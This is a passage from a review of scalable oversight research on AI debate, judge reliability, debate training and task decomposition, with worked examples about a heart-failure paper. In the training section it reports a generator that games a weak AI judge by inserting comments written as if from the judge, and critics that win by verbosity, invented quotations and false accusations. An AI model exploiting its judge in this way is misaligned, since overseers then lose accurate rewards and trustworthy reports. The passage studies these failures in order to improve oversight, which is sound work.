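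The heart-failure paper is less robust. Its conclusion depends on four claims: the laboratory identified the variant correctly, the records show the right drug, the diagnoses are accurate, and the analysis missed no confounder. These four claims alone are not a problem, because a chain of four has a ρ of 4, about the same as the argument from 66 papers. But if the defender supports the claim about confounders by listing 50 possible ones and arguing that each is harmless, a mistake about any of them could overturn the conclusion, and ρ is 50.

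That list of confounders may always be incomplete, which is a worse fault than its sensitivity. It therefore can't meet Li and colleagues' requirement that people be able to verify easily that correct answers to the smaller questions would settle the larger one. A challenger can name a missing confounder it knows of, but the rules of the debate can't reveal one that neither debater has thought of.

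Researchers can make a fragile argument more stable by collecting more evidence. Suppose they repeat the analysis in nine countries and find the doubled risk in eight. Under a majority rule, four of those eight results would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, which gives a ρ of only 2. But the nine studies may share a mistake, for example if they all rely on the same faulty test for the variant. The challenger could then find an error easily, by picking any of the eight, but the argument's stability would not help the judge recognise that the test was faulty.

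Requiring a stable argument also excludes some true results. A finding may rest on one measurement that nobody can repeat soon, such as an observation of a rare astronomical event. If interpreting it takes many delicate steps, an honest defender could lose for lack of a stable argument.

### How a judge's mistakes affect training

Most theory of debate describes a single game in which both debaters know how the judge will decide. In training, the AI systems have to learn this from the judge's verdicts. Lechner and colleagues studied this learning problem in November 2026. In their model, one AI proposes a yes-or-no answer to each of a long series of questions, two debaters argue about it, and the judge gives a verdict. The AI never sees the correct answers, and it knows only that the judge's standard is one of a given set.

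They proved that a few wrong verdicts can do a great deal of harm. For any number d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes only d mistakes if the judge is always right. If she misjudges k debates, every learner makes a number of mistakes that is at least proportional to d × k. In ordinary learning, where the AI sees an answer key with k errors, the number of mistakes can stay within

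k + O(√(kL) + L),

where L measures how hard the problem is to learn.

Suppose there are 10,000 questions, d and L are both 20, and the unknown constants in the formulas are 1. If the judge misjudges 50 debates, or 0.5% of them, the AI gives about 1,000 wrong answers. An AI that learns from an answer key with 50 errors gives about 100. Its error rate also approaches the key's over time, while in debate the AI's error rate may never approach the judge's. Lechner and colleagues proved that such problems exist but not that they are common, so typical debate training may go much better than this.

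They found another case in which competing debaters can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Competing debaters choose arguments to win, and those arguments may not reveal the most about the judge's standard. But cooperation isn't a simple remedy, because the cooperating debaters in the model both want to find the truth, and an opponent is there to protect the judge when an AI doesn't.

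Lechner and colleagues also question the PSPACE result's assumption that AI systems are more capable than people mainly because they can compute more. They think an AI's advantage is more likely to come from facts it has learned about the world. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a problem that is extremely hard in general. They suggest it succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature.

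If they are right, cross-examination helps a judge who lacks time more than one who lacks knowledge. A debater can break a calculation of a million steps into gates that anyone can check. But it may not be able to break down a claim that proteins with a certain change usually fold badly, if it learned this from millions of examples and can't state the reason. The debaters could test the claim on new proteins, but then the evidence would come from the laboratory rather than the debate.

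### Yudkowsky and Irving on whether oversight can work

In August 2026, Irving discussed these questions for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superhuman AI since the 2000s. They met at ILIAD III, a research conference, and gustaf (2026) published the discussion as *Transcript*. They began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and each raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected that current human institutions, or any similar ones, could not achieve superalignment, the task of making superhuman AI safe. Irving signaled that he strongly disagreed.

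The theory of debate gives good support to Yudkowsky's pessimism. Its guarantees hold only if the judge is reliable, the argument is stable and training finds the honest strategy, and a capable AI needs only to find a case where one of these conditions fails. Training may even teach it to look for such cases. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave an example from the board game Go, where an AI that trains only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat this opponent, then loses badly to strong players. A human judge whose abilities stay the same could have a similar effect on the AI systems she trains. Irving also said that no current oversight method is certain to work at scale, and that evidence from today's systems may not apply once AI passes human ability. If a method fails only then, people may discover the failure too late to correct it.

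Irving's best reply is that researchers can discover some of these failures in advance. Barnes found obfuscated arguments by watching people debate physics, years before AI systems could have caused the problem. Theorists have since identified a class of arguments that avoids it and proved how much searching those arguments require. Resolution, the research organisation Irving co-founded, plans to look for other obstacles in mathematical models and small experiments, so that it can tell AI companies which training methods fail and which work. He expects AI to speed up the mathematics in particular, because a computer can check proofs. He also thinks the methods may not need to be perfect, because an AI that starts out close enough to good behaviour might help keep later systems close to it.

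Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, and a better protocol helps only if companies use it. Irving told Reed that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and that companies racing each other would find it hard to adopt them. He thought a method two to ten times slower might be usable during a temporary pause in AI development, and he wanted development to slow down immediately. His disagreement with Yudkowsky therefore depends on whether governments and a few company leaders would accept slower, more expensive methods, which can't be determined by proving theorems about debate.

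Experiments have not settled the technical side either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether debates between real language models need as few queries as their theorem predicts. Irving said that current models can keep up an adversarial argument for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines, whereas people can debate for hours and exchange hundreds of points. Tests with today's models may therefore provide little evidence about long debates, where the theory predicts the greatest benefit.

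## What debate experiments show about human and AI judges

The theorems about debate assume skilled debaters and a judge who is right about the step she checks. Experiments put people or existing AI models in these roles and count how often the judge picks the correct answer. Most compare debate either with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it, or with a judge who answers without help.

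### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success for debate, after earlier trials with shorter debates had found no significant difference. Human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, read a science-fiction story and argued for opposing answers to a question about it. A human judge, who could not read the story, saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software confirmed as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

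AI debaters soon improved. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which used similar stories, human judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with an AI consultant and 88% after a debate between two AI models. The figures for AI judges were 48%, 54% and 76%. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments each time and keeping the one that another model expected to work best. This made judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the debater with the true answer more than its opponent, but more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

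These judges could not see a document that the debaters could quote. The side with the true answer can usually find a passage that supports it, and the judge needs no expertise to read the passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used nine tasks and AI judges to test whether debate also helps when no text is hidden from the judge. On tasks with a hidden text, all but the weakest judge did better with a debate than alone, but they did better still when they could read the text themselves. On questions in mathematics, logic and science with no hidden text, debate gave judges who were weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. Extra rounds of debate made no difference.

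A journal referee who cannot see the patients' records is much like the judges in the story experiments, and debaters could quote the records to her. If she has all the evidence but doesn't understand the genetics, these experiments give her much less reason to expect a debate to help.

### Why consultancy is easy to beat

In all three studies, the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case, to represent an AI that has learned to sound truthful whether or not it is. It also makes consultancy comparable with debate, where one of the two sides is always wrong. But an AI that knows the right answer will usually defend it if free to choose, and then consultancy looks much better.

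Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the consultant is right half the time, her accuracy is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%.

If the consultant is right 84% of the time, her accuracy is

0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.4 = 82%.

If debate brought her to 75%, that would look like a 10-point gain in the first case and a 7-point loss in the second, even though she judges consultants equally well in both.

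The 84% comes from the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, where it is how often the consultant picked the right answer on text questions with no hidden passage. The study compared open consultancy, the set-up that Recchia and colleagues' freelancers faced, with a version of debate in which one side could also choose its answer. Overall, judges were about as accurate in open consultancy as in debate, or more so. But consultants convinced the judge about as often when they had chosen the wrong answer as when they had chosen the right one, whereas opponents in debate exposed many more of the wrong choices. Judges in debate also rejected more right answers. This makes debate a poor choice for an AI that is nearly always right, but a better one if training has taught the AI to defend falsehoods.

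### Laypeople who start with false beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. The test collected 507 judgements about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror-image molecules, 3D-printed organs and supersonic aircraft. The judges were laypeople recruited online, and each saw only one debate or consultancy.

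Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. Where one camp was too large, the researchers dropped some of its members at random, so that about half of the final sample held the false belief. Participants then answered a narrower question on the same subject, such as what American policy on supersonic passenger flight was in the 1970s, and said how confident they were. They then read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per turn, and answered the narrower question again.

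| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, then 68% | 57%, then 73% |

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the final score is poor. If all 92 people had guessed at random between the two possible answers, they would have had about a 9% chance of doing at least as well as they did after the debate. Among people who started with the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

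The low starting point also makes the gain look larger than it is. Replacing these participants' beliefs with random guesses would have raised their accuracy from 41% to 50%, which is over half of the improvement. Debate did more than this, since 35% of the people who were wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who were right. In consultancy the two shares were 41% and 44%, so the consultant was about as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one. Consultancy also raised participants' confidence by 16 points.

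The consultant was again wrong half the time by design, so the experiment shows little about how debate compares with asking an AI for its own answer. Five of the AI models that Carro and colleagues used as judges got between 85% and 93% of the questions right before they saw any debate. A layperson who copied the answers of one of those models would have done far better than the people who read debates. Copying an AI's answers fails when the AI is deceptive. Debate should help in that case, but the experiment offers only modest evidence that it does.

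Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

Some of the official answers are also debatable. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, using reliable sources for the true ones, and no domain experts checked them. In the question about supersonic flight, the "false" statement is that the United States paid for research into it and later gave up because it was not viable. But the government did pay Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner until Congress ended the funding in 1971. A judge who knew this could have lost marks for believing the statement.

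### Groups of three

Combining several judges' verdicts gave the best human results. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The participants hadn't voted as groups, so the researchers calculated what each group would have decided. By simple majority, 43.1% of the groups were right before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

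Weighting by confidence therefore added two correct groups out of 72, both before and after the debate. The gain was 19.4 points either way. Much of that comes from the arithmetic of majorities, which exaggerates any change from below 50% to above it. If individuals have a probability p of being right and judge independently, a majority of three is right with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If debate raised individual accuracy from 47% to 60%, matching the 13-point net gain among these 216 people, the accuracy of a majority vote would rise by 19 points, from 45.5% to 64.8%. Voting can increase the gain from debate, but it cannot help a group whose members are still mostly wrong.

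Discussing the debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In a separate experiment, groups talked about the debate in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes, and their individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Confidence was more useful for identifying correct judgements. Participants who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident. Only 28% of judgements met that threshold, so an overseer would need another way to decide the rest.

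A search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no debate trial in which specialists judged claims in their own field. The judges in the older human studies described here were mostly students and hired annotators. Specialists might do much better, because they would recognise many false claims without help, but they might also gain less from the debate. In Carro and colleagues' data, people who were less confident beforehand improved by about four points more than the others, though the difference was not statistically significant. A useful trial would give cardiologists debates about heart-failure papers with known errors, and compare their verdicts with those of cardiologists who had the same papers and the same time but no debaters.

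### Mixed results for AI judges

Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI models on the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, and no other model improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B had a statistically significant drop from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the stronger AI judges already knew most of the answers.

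The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false general belief, as the human participants did. Debate then improved some models' accuracy, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50% to 60%, but made almost no difference to others. In an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated people of particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Instructions can give an AI a false belief without removing the correct facts it learned in training, so neither result is strong evidence of how an AI would judge a question it doesn't understand.

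Conformity was a problem in panels of AI judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring the copies to agree lowered the panels' accuracy from 49% to 44%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Those judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

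### When a weak judge can use a critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a rule that would predict when debate works. One AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic, which was free to agree, said whether it was right. A weaker AI, which could see everything the debaters saw, then gave a verdict. The study compared debate with open consultancy, so an artificially weak baseline did not inflate debate's results.

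The experiment used five pairs of stronger and weaker models. The score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and had no significant effect for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the gain came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

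In the successful pairs, unlike the others, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic reported. In one unsuccessful pair, the share of examined correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The judge had begun to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it, which resembles automation bias in human overseers. There were only five pairs, and both conditions were missing in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether either condition would be enough by itself.

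The same researchers later added mathematics problems. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The two accounts are compatible if a judge needs some skill to test an objection at all.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. The opening contained what the judge needed, such as an input that makes the program fail or an example that contradicts the proposed rule for a puzzle. Judges who had seen it scored within three points of the critic itself. They had learned nearly everything the critic knew, so the rebuttals added more argument but little new knowledge.

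For tasks this short, an overseer may need only an answer, one independent criticism and time to check it. This is the same method as using AI critics, and it involves no real exchange between the two sides. These tasks hardly test long debates, which in theory should help most.

### Training AI systems to debate

Debate's inventors proposed it as a training method, but none of the experiments above trained their models to win debates. A previous attempt at such training did not make judges significantly more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early gain on questions about stories.

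The newer question is whether debate prevents reward hacking, in which an AI learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which works like RLHF but with an AI as the judge. The judge was a weaker Gemini model that did not change during training. It read each solution eight times and voted each time on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes accepting its solution, so six acceptances gave it 0.75. In the debate version, a critic also argued that the solution was wrong and received the rest of the reward, 0.25 in this example. The generator and the critic were the same model with different instructions. The researchers had the correct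 answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

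The stability matters more than the small two-point gain. A company that trains an AI on questions nobody can answer cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so it cannot stop training at the best moment.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though Kenton and colleagues point out that a critic may need more room to explain a subtle error. In some runs they told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded for getting solutions rejected. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and false accusations. Letting the generator reply in those runs kept the judge accurate for longer. Rebuttals may matter more in training than in Elasky and colleagues'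 tests, because a critic trained to win makes more false claims that need rebutting.

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The generator's solutions improved, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections that the judge believed. This problem with the critic was more pronounced than in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who compare the two.

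Debate could train an AI to produce better solutions even if the judge's verdicts are too unreliable for deciding about a single paper. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The generator is still three times as likely to be rewarded for a correct solution, so it keeps learning. But a journal that used the same debates to decide which papers to publish would reject 70% of the sound ones.

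### Debaters far more capable than the judge

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what happens as the gap in ability widens. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from a public site where users compare chatbots. A model rated 400 points above another should win about 10 of every 11 comparisons. They then had many pairs of models play four games that represent oversight, including debate, and fitted lines to the results.

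More capable judges did better in debates on questions about common misconceptions, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues used fitted lines to project how often a trusted model could successfully oversee one 400 points stronger, if necessary through a chain of increasingly capable models. The projected success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for spotting a hidden enemy in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding sabotage in code and 9.4% for stopping an AI from escaping in a simulation.

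Debate's lead over the other games comes mostly from its higher chance baseline. A judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play in the other three games almost never wins. The projection puts debate less than two points above chance. The finding that stronger debaters were no harder to judge is more encouraging, but these debaters had only been told to argue for a side. They had not been trained against the judge, unlike the critic that Kenton and colleagues later trained, which learned to win by writing more.

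## Dividing a problem into parts that different people check

Decomposition means splitting a task into parts small enough for a person to check separately. Every part gets checked without anyone having to understand the whole, whereas in a debate the AI systems choose which step the judge checks. For the heart-failure paper, a geneticist could confirm that the laboratory identified the variant correctly, a pharmacist that the records show the right drug, and a cardiologist that the diagnoses are accurate, all without reading the rest of the paper.

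### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

The research organisation Ought called this idea factored cognition and explained it in *Factored Cognition* with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy also gets 15 minutes but works so fast that the person receives its answer immediately. If each of those 100 copies can hand tasks to 100 more, the group has 10,101 members and can put about 2,500 hours of work into the question, though no member works for more than 15 minutes.

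The questions form a tree. The top question is whether the variant doubles the risk of heart failure. Someone splits it into sub-questions, such as whether the diagnoses are accurate, and other people split those again until they reach questions that a person can answer directly, such as whether one patient's ultrasound report describes heart failure. People answer these last questions, the leaves of the tree, and pass their answers up to whoever asked. That person combines the answers and passes the result up in the same way.

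Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. A person, H, works with several copies of an AI, X:

1. H receives a question and writes a sub-question that would help her answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H writes another one in the light of that answer, and repeats this a fixed number of times.
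3. H answers the original question.
4. Training teaches X to give H's answer directly, without the sub-questions.

At first the AI answers at random, so it can learn only what the human expert can work out alone. Once the AI has learned the easy answers, the expert can use them to answer slightly harder questions, which the AI then learns to answer too. The splitting can be inefficient, as long as the expert and several copies of the AI do a little better together than one copy does alone. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The expert could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption, and then decide how much weight to give each answer.

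Their experiments used a hand-written algorithm in place of H on five mathematical tasks. In one, X had to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. The algorithm split a question about 40 repetitions into two questions about 20. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did from correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments are no evidence that people can split real problems this way, because no people took part.

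After training, the finished X also answers in one go, without a tree, and may use a quite different route from H's. A hospital that received X's verdict on the heart-failure paper would have no leaves to check, so people need the tree itself to judge a single paper.

### Ten minutes each on the same puzzle

In a 2017 post on his blog, bshlgrs, Buck Shlegeris had already suggested a test with human participants. In relay programming, players take turns working on a hard programming puzzle for about ten minutes each. His example was to find the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes. He didn't expect to get far in ten minutes, but he was 75% confident that he could solve it in five hours. The exercise tests whether 30 people with ten minutes each can do as well as one person with five hours.

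Ought (2018) started a project called Relay late that year to see how people would divide the work if they did not have to use a tree of questions. Its organiser reports in *solving math problems by relay* that the groups did not find the problems easy. He could not tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software, and he thought he could conclude little about the larger question.

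In this format, the notes grow with every turn, so a player could spend the whole ten minutes reading what earlier players have written. If reading takes six of the ten minutes, a five-hour problem needs 75 players instead of 30. A tree avoids most of this reading by showing each person only her own question, but then she may not know enough to answer it.

### Rating summaries of books without reading the books

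In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues ran a much larger trial at OpenAI. They split each novel into about 200 passages of roughly 450 words. A version of GPT-3 summarised every passage, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. The researchers also gave the model its summaries of earlier parts for some context.

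People trained the model by writing summaries and by comparing pairs of the model's summaries. They judged each summary only against the text it directly summarised, which at the higher levels was a set of other summaries. This saved a lot of time, because reading a whole book took over 12 hours and summarising it took more time on top of that. Together, the two took more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

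For the final test, the researchers paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write their own summaries, and rate the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They also scored lower than the model's work on any of the smaller tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this drop to errors that build up from level to level.

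Some errors came from splitting the text into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but a rater who saw only the passage could easily have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues also worried about themes that an author builds from many small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor to include in the summary of its passage, so the theme never reaches the summary of the whole book.

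### Questions about clinical trials

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) at Ought applied the idea to a research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers, including reports of randomised clinical trials. Their starting program found the most relevant paragraph, then answered from it. The developers compared its answers with correct ones, used a record of every step to find which had failed, and improved that step, often by splitting it further. They repeated this until the program did well, then measured its accuracy on papers they had set aside.

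| Question | Starting program | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups of patients did they compare? | 55% | 86% |
| How many patients kept to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |

The record of steps made mistakes easy to locate. On the last question, the starting program wrongly reported 51 times that the paper didn't mention the answer, each time because it had selected the wrong paragraphs. When the developers supplied the right paragraphs and changed nothing else, accuracy rose to 77%.

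The gains are weaker evidence for splitting questions the way people reason. To decide whether a trial used a placebo, the refined program identified each group of patients and checked whether its treatment looked like a placebo, as the developers would have done. It also checked every paragraph separately for the answer, and nearly all the improvement came from this cruder step. A simple search for words such as "placebo" reached 94%, though it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

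The developers also had the correct answers, so they knew which runs had gone wrong before they looked for the faulty step. An overseer without those answers would have to check the steps of every run.

### A trial with crowd workers in 2026

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a more recent trial, in which an AI system split tasks and delegated parts to crowd workers. Delegation helped when the parts were independent, as in factual questions and reading comprehension, but hurt when the task required judging the whole or needed expertise that the workers lacked.

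The system failed completely at deciding whether an AI assistant was deceiving someone in a conversation. It wrote sub-questions about the subject of the conversation and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so workers could have answered them all correctly without learning anything about deception. On logic puzzles, it translated each character's statement into formal logic but left out the step of solving the puzzle. The researchers suggest first identifying the type of task and then choosing splitting instructions to suit it.

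A later paper, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), says it is still unknown which tasks people can usefully split and how to split them without losing the purpose of the check. Bowkis and colleagues are unsure whether such methods would work for research tasks with no clear standard of success.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose 200 people each check one part of a paper, and each has a 1% chance of misjudging it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody makes a mistake is

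0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

On average there will be two mistakes. For a 95% chance of no mistakes, each person could misjudge only about one part in 3,900. A summary of a novel can still be useful with two small mistakes among 200 passages, but two small mistakes often invalidate a proof.

The harm from these mistakes depends on what the people report to the overseer. If they only approve or object and the paper is sound, every mistake is a false alarm, and an overseer who rejects the paper after any objection will do so 87% of the time. But if one part is faulty, the person checking it will still catch the fault 99% of the time.

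The overseer can prevent most rejections of sound papers by having someone more careful recheck each objection. A sound paper produces only about two false alarms. If the second person wrongly upholds 5% of false alarms, the chance of rejecting a sound paper falls from 87% to about 10%. However, she may also dismiss some real faults.

This doesn't work when people pass answers up instead of objections, because a wrong answer looks like any other. The remedy then is to have two people answer each yes-or-no question separately and a third settle any disagreement, which gives the same result as a majority vote of three. If each person is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The chance of getting all 200 answers right rises from 13% to 94%. The first two people disagree on only about four questions, so this takes roughly 404 judgements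 instead of 200.

Redundancy helps much less if some questions mislead everyone. Suppose each person is still wrong 1% of the time, but a fifth of those errors are on questions that everyone gets wrong. The chance of getting all 200 answers right is then only about 64%, and adding more people cannot raise it above 67%. The program evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues would have had this problem, because they tended to miss the same faults.

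An overseer can also test the final answer independently of the parts, for example by looking for the doubled risk in another country's patients. Suppose such a test catches 90% of wrong conclusions and never rejects a right one. If all the parts are right only 13% of the time, and any mistake makes the conclusion wrong, about 61% of the conclusions that pass will be right. Adding redundancy raises this to over 99% if mistakes are independent.

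A top-level check is of little use if the checker sees only what the others have passed up. The summary about a marriage proposal reads well, and so does a summary that gives the wrong number of patients in the heart-failure paper. Wu and colleagues suggested letting raters consult the original book when the summaries were contradictory or confusing. They didn't try it, partly because their models could read only short texts.

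### Faults between the parts

All these calculations assume that a paper is sound if each of its parts is. Reppert and colleagues cite work by Press and others in which language models got about 40% of questions wrong despite answering every sub-question correctly.

The definition of a term can change between parts. One part of the heart-failure paper might count any hospital admission with that diagnosis as heart failure, while another counts only patients whose ultrasound shows a weak heart. If the paper uses the broad definition for carriers of the variant and the narrow one for everyone else, it could report a doubled risk that doesn't exist. Both definitions are reasonable, so two cardiologists who each saw only one part could each approve the part they saw.

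A paper can also use one assumption twice and present the results as independent evidence. Suppose the dose column is empty for the six largest hospitals, and the analysis assumes that their patients received the standard dose. One part reports that carriers received no more of the drug than other patients. Another part adjusts for dose and still finds the doubled risk. Whoever combines these results sees two separate reasons to rule out dose as the explanation, but both fail if the large hospitals gave higher doses.

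Comparing every part with every other part isn't practical, since 200 parts make 19,900 pairs. Some faults also involve three or more parts. People need to know which parts depend on each other, and that information is easily lost when the problem is split.

### What a claim loses outside its context

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, studied this loss in automated fact-checking. An AI system splits a text into short claims, searches for evidence on each, judges each one and combines the scores. The researchers compared three ways of splitting the text against checking it whole.

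Splitting claims into parts tended to help weak checkers and harm strong ones. On claims from Wikipedia, a weak model, AlignScore, scored 54.8% on whole claims and between 52.2% and 56.9% on split ones, depending on the method. A stronger model, MiniCheck, scored 80.0% on whole claims and between 71.1% and 76.8% on split ones. These scores give equal weight to true and false claims, so guessing would score 50%.

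Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity k, e the chance that a search for evidence misleads it, and E the total chance of error from splitting and from the extra searches. Splitting a text of complexity k₀ into claims of complexity k₁ changes accuracy by

A(k₁)(1 − E) − A(k₀)(1 − e).

Suppose e is 5% and E is 20%. If a weak checker is 70% accurate on the whole text and 90% accurate on simple claims, splitting the text into claims raises overall accuracy from about 67% to 72%. If a strong checker is 88% accurate on the whole text and 93% accurate on simple claims, splitting lowers overall accuracy from about 84% to 74%.

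In another experiment, the researchers varied the length of the text and the number of claims. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For texts of nine sentences, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

Hu and colleagues examined cases where splitting had made the results worse. They found claims that had unclear pronouns or had lost details or linking words such as "because" or "unlike". Some splits repeated the same fact several times or changed its meaning. On one set of chatbot answers, asking a model to find and correct such errors in its own split raised the score from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% from checking the answers whole.

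The checkers were all fairly old AI models. If people behave the same way, splitting a problem would help a layperson check a long paper but could make a specialist worse at judging a short argument she already understands.

When a claim is split into parts, the evidence needs to be split too. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims improved fact-checking only when each part came with evidence that matched it. Repeating the evidence for the whole claim with every part helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Someone checking whether patients took the right drug therefore needs the prescription records, and may do worse if given the whole paper instead.

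### Blocks that state everything they rely on

One way to avoid losing context is to write it into every part. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite mathematical proofs as blocks of ordinary language. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them. It also names the other blocks it relies on, and no block may rely on itself, directly or through other blocks.

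The model then checks one block at a time. It takes the conclusions of the named blocks as given, and asks whether the argument has met their conditions and proves what it is supposed to prove. If no block is longer than L and assumptions are nested at most D levels deep, the reading for each check is at most a constant times

L(L + D + 1),

however many blocks the proof has. OSVerify also splits solutions, but its error proposer rereads the full solution for every piece.

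In an example from Barkallah and colleagues, an AI-written proof for a competition problem shows early on that a set of numbers can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step uses this as if it showed that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement and not the second. In the block version, the earlier conclusion is right beside the argument that misuses it, and the model detected the difference.

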